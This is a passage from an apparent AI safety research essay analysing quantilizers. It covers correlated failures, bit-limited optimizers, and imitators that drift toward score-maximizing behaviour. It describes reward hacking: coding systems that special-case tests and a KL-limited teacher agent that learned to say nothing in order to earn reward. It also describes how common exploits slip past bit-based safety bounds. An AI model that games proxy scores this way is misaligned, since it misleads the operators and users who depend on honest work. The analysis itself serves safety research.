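Copying is harder to avoid. If 1,000 companies each ask a programmer to write the same tool, and the exploit rate is 1%, about 10 of them get a special-cased program. At $200 each, the total damage is about $2,000. If a single supplier instead quantilizes once with q = 0.1 and sends the chosen program to all 1,000 companies, there is up to a 10% chance that every company gets a special-cased program. If each still loses $200, the expected damage is up to $20,000, which is 10 times the damage from the human-written programs and within the bound. But 1,000 failures on the same day might overwhelm the people who repair them. If that raises the loss to $1,000 per company, the expected damage is up to $100,000, or 50 times the damage from the human-written programs.

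Sanctions affect both how often people misbehave and how much harm they do. An engineer may avoid special-casing for fear of dismissal, and a quantilizer that samples from human behaviour inherits this restraint even though nobody can dismiss it, which is an advantage of using human behaviour as the base distribution. But sanctions also cut misconduct short. If a company usually dismisses a cheating engineer after three bad programs, the decision to start cheating leads to three bad programs. If nobody checks the AI system's work, the same decision might lead to 300.

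People may also ask for different things when a machine does the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machine agents on tasks that gave the people an incentive to cheat. People asked for cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do. Choosing a proxy score is an indirect instruction of this kind. A manager who would never tell an engineer to fake a test result might still give the coding system a score that is highest for faked results. More of the exploits would then rank above the cut-off, even if the exploit rate in the base distribution stayed the same.

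### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a few bits of output

Another objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. The limit is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. Restricting a powerful AI system's output is an old idea that safety researchers had generally found unsatisfactory, so if the equivalence holds, quantilizers might seem to add little.

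The first half of the argument shows that a quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strings of bits, each of which encodes a strategy, with any bits after the end of the strategy ignored. A strategy that takes 20 bits to write down then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The best such strategy has enough probability to fill the whole slice of a quantilizer with q = 1/2²⁰, so everything in the slice must score at least as well as that strategy.

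The second half shows that the limited optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer if it gets a few extra bits. A pseudorandom generator, a fixed program that produces random-looking numbers, can list strategies drawn from the base distribution. With q = 0.1, about one entry in 10 belongs to the top tenth, and the first 64 entries have a 99.9% chance of including at least one such strategy. Six bits are enough to point to any of the 64, which is 2.7 more than the 3.3 in the formula. The difference stays about the same for smaller q.

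The first half depends on a rich encoding, meaning that any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least about 1 in 2ⁿ. Random computer programs have this property, since a short program can specify a long course of action. Random movements in the physical world might have it too, because a few of them would amount to walking to a computer and typing a short program.

Best-of-n sampling nearly implements the second half, since the score picks one of n draws, which takes log₂ n bits. The selected outputs diverge from the base distribution by slightly less than that. A formula that Wahi cites limits the divergence to ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.2 bits for n = 100, compared with 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer.

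A limit on bits protects well against plans that need a long description, such as the source code of a hostile AI, but like a limit on distance, it protects poorly against common exploits. Selecting an exploit with a base rate of ε takes only log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 6.6 bits for special-casing.

The operator also needs to know how many bits of selection good work requires. If 5% of attempts work, 4.3 bits could be enough to submit a working program every time, and exploits can then make up at most 20% of the selected slice. On a harder task that the model solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts, reliable honest success takes at least 10 bits. The exploit could fill the entire slice after 6.6 bits, so the bound would stop ruling anything out before honest success became reliable.

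### Do people favour simple strategies?

One objection to the equivalence is that a base distribution derived from people need not favour short programs. "Say nothing for the whole conversation" is a very short description, but few people paid to hold a conversation would do it. A strategy that takes 20 bits to describe may therefore be far rarer than one in a million among people, so the first half of the argument fails.

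The second half still holds, but the list now contains only things that people might do. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A perfect 0.25-quantilizer built on their behaviour succeeds every time. An optimizer limited to two bits can pick the best of four human attempts, so it succeeds 94% of the time. The optimizer can only choose which human attempt the robot copies, however intelligent it is.

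In practice the quantilizer would sample from a model trained to imitate people, and the model may be biased towards simple strategies even if people aren't. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could explain the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts a person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then switches to maximizing the score. Both programs fit the training data equally well, because the event never happens in it. If the switch takes n extra bits of code, the second program keeps at least 1/2ⁿ of the first one's weight. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns some probability to score-maximizing behaviour,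 even if the people it learned from would never behave that way.

More training data helps very little, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns limits on KL divergence, but it also applies to a quantilizer that chooses among whole plans if q is as small as about 1/2ⁿ, where n is the length of the theorem's extra code in bits. They describe the general part of this code, which includes a search for high-scoring strategies, as small. But even 100 bytes is 800 bits, and a quantilizer with q = one in a million has only about 20 bits of selection. The theorem therefore seems more worrying for systems that train under a generous limit on total divergence than for quantilizers at practical values of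 q.

Some simple behaviour needs far fewer bits. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited its total KL divergence from the language model Mixtral over each conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats (29 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the silence was established, Mixtral also predicted that it would continue. With a limit of 10 nats (14 bits), the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

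Ten nats of KL divergence is enough to make certain a behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They did not count, so it is an informed guess that the model produces this behaviour more often than people do. If they are right, an operator who estimated the exploit rate from human records would set q too low for the model that the system samples from.

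Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 3%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true model is among those it considers, then with high probability it never overestimates how likely the person is to do anything. A quantilizer that made no action more than 1/q times as likely as this imitator does would then also make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the person does.

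Nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently when the paper appeared. It also would not make common exploits any rarer. If a person special-cases the tests 1% of the time, and the records are long enough for every plausible model to predict that rate, the cautious imitator will special-case them about 1% of the time too.
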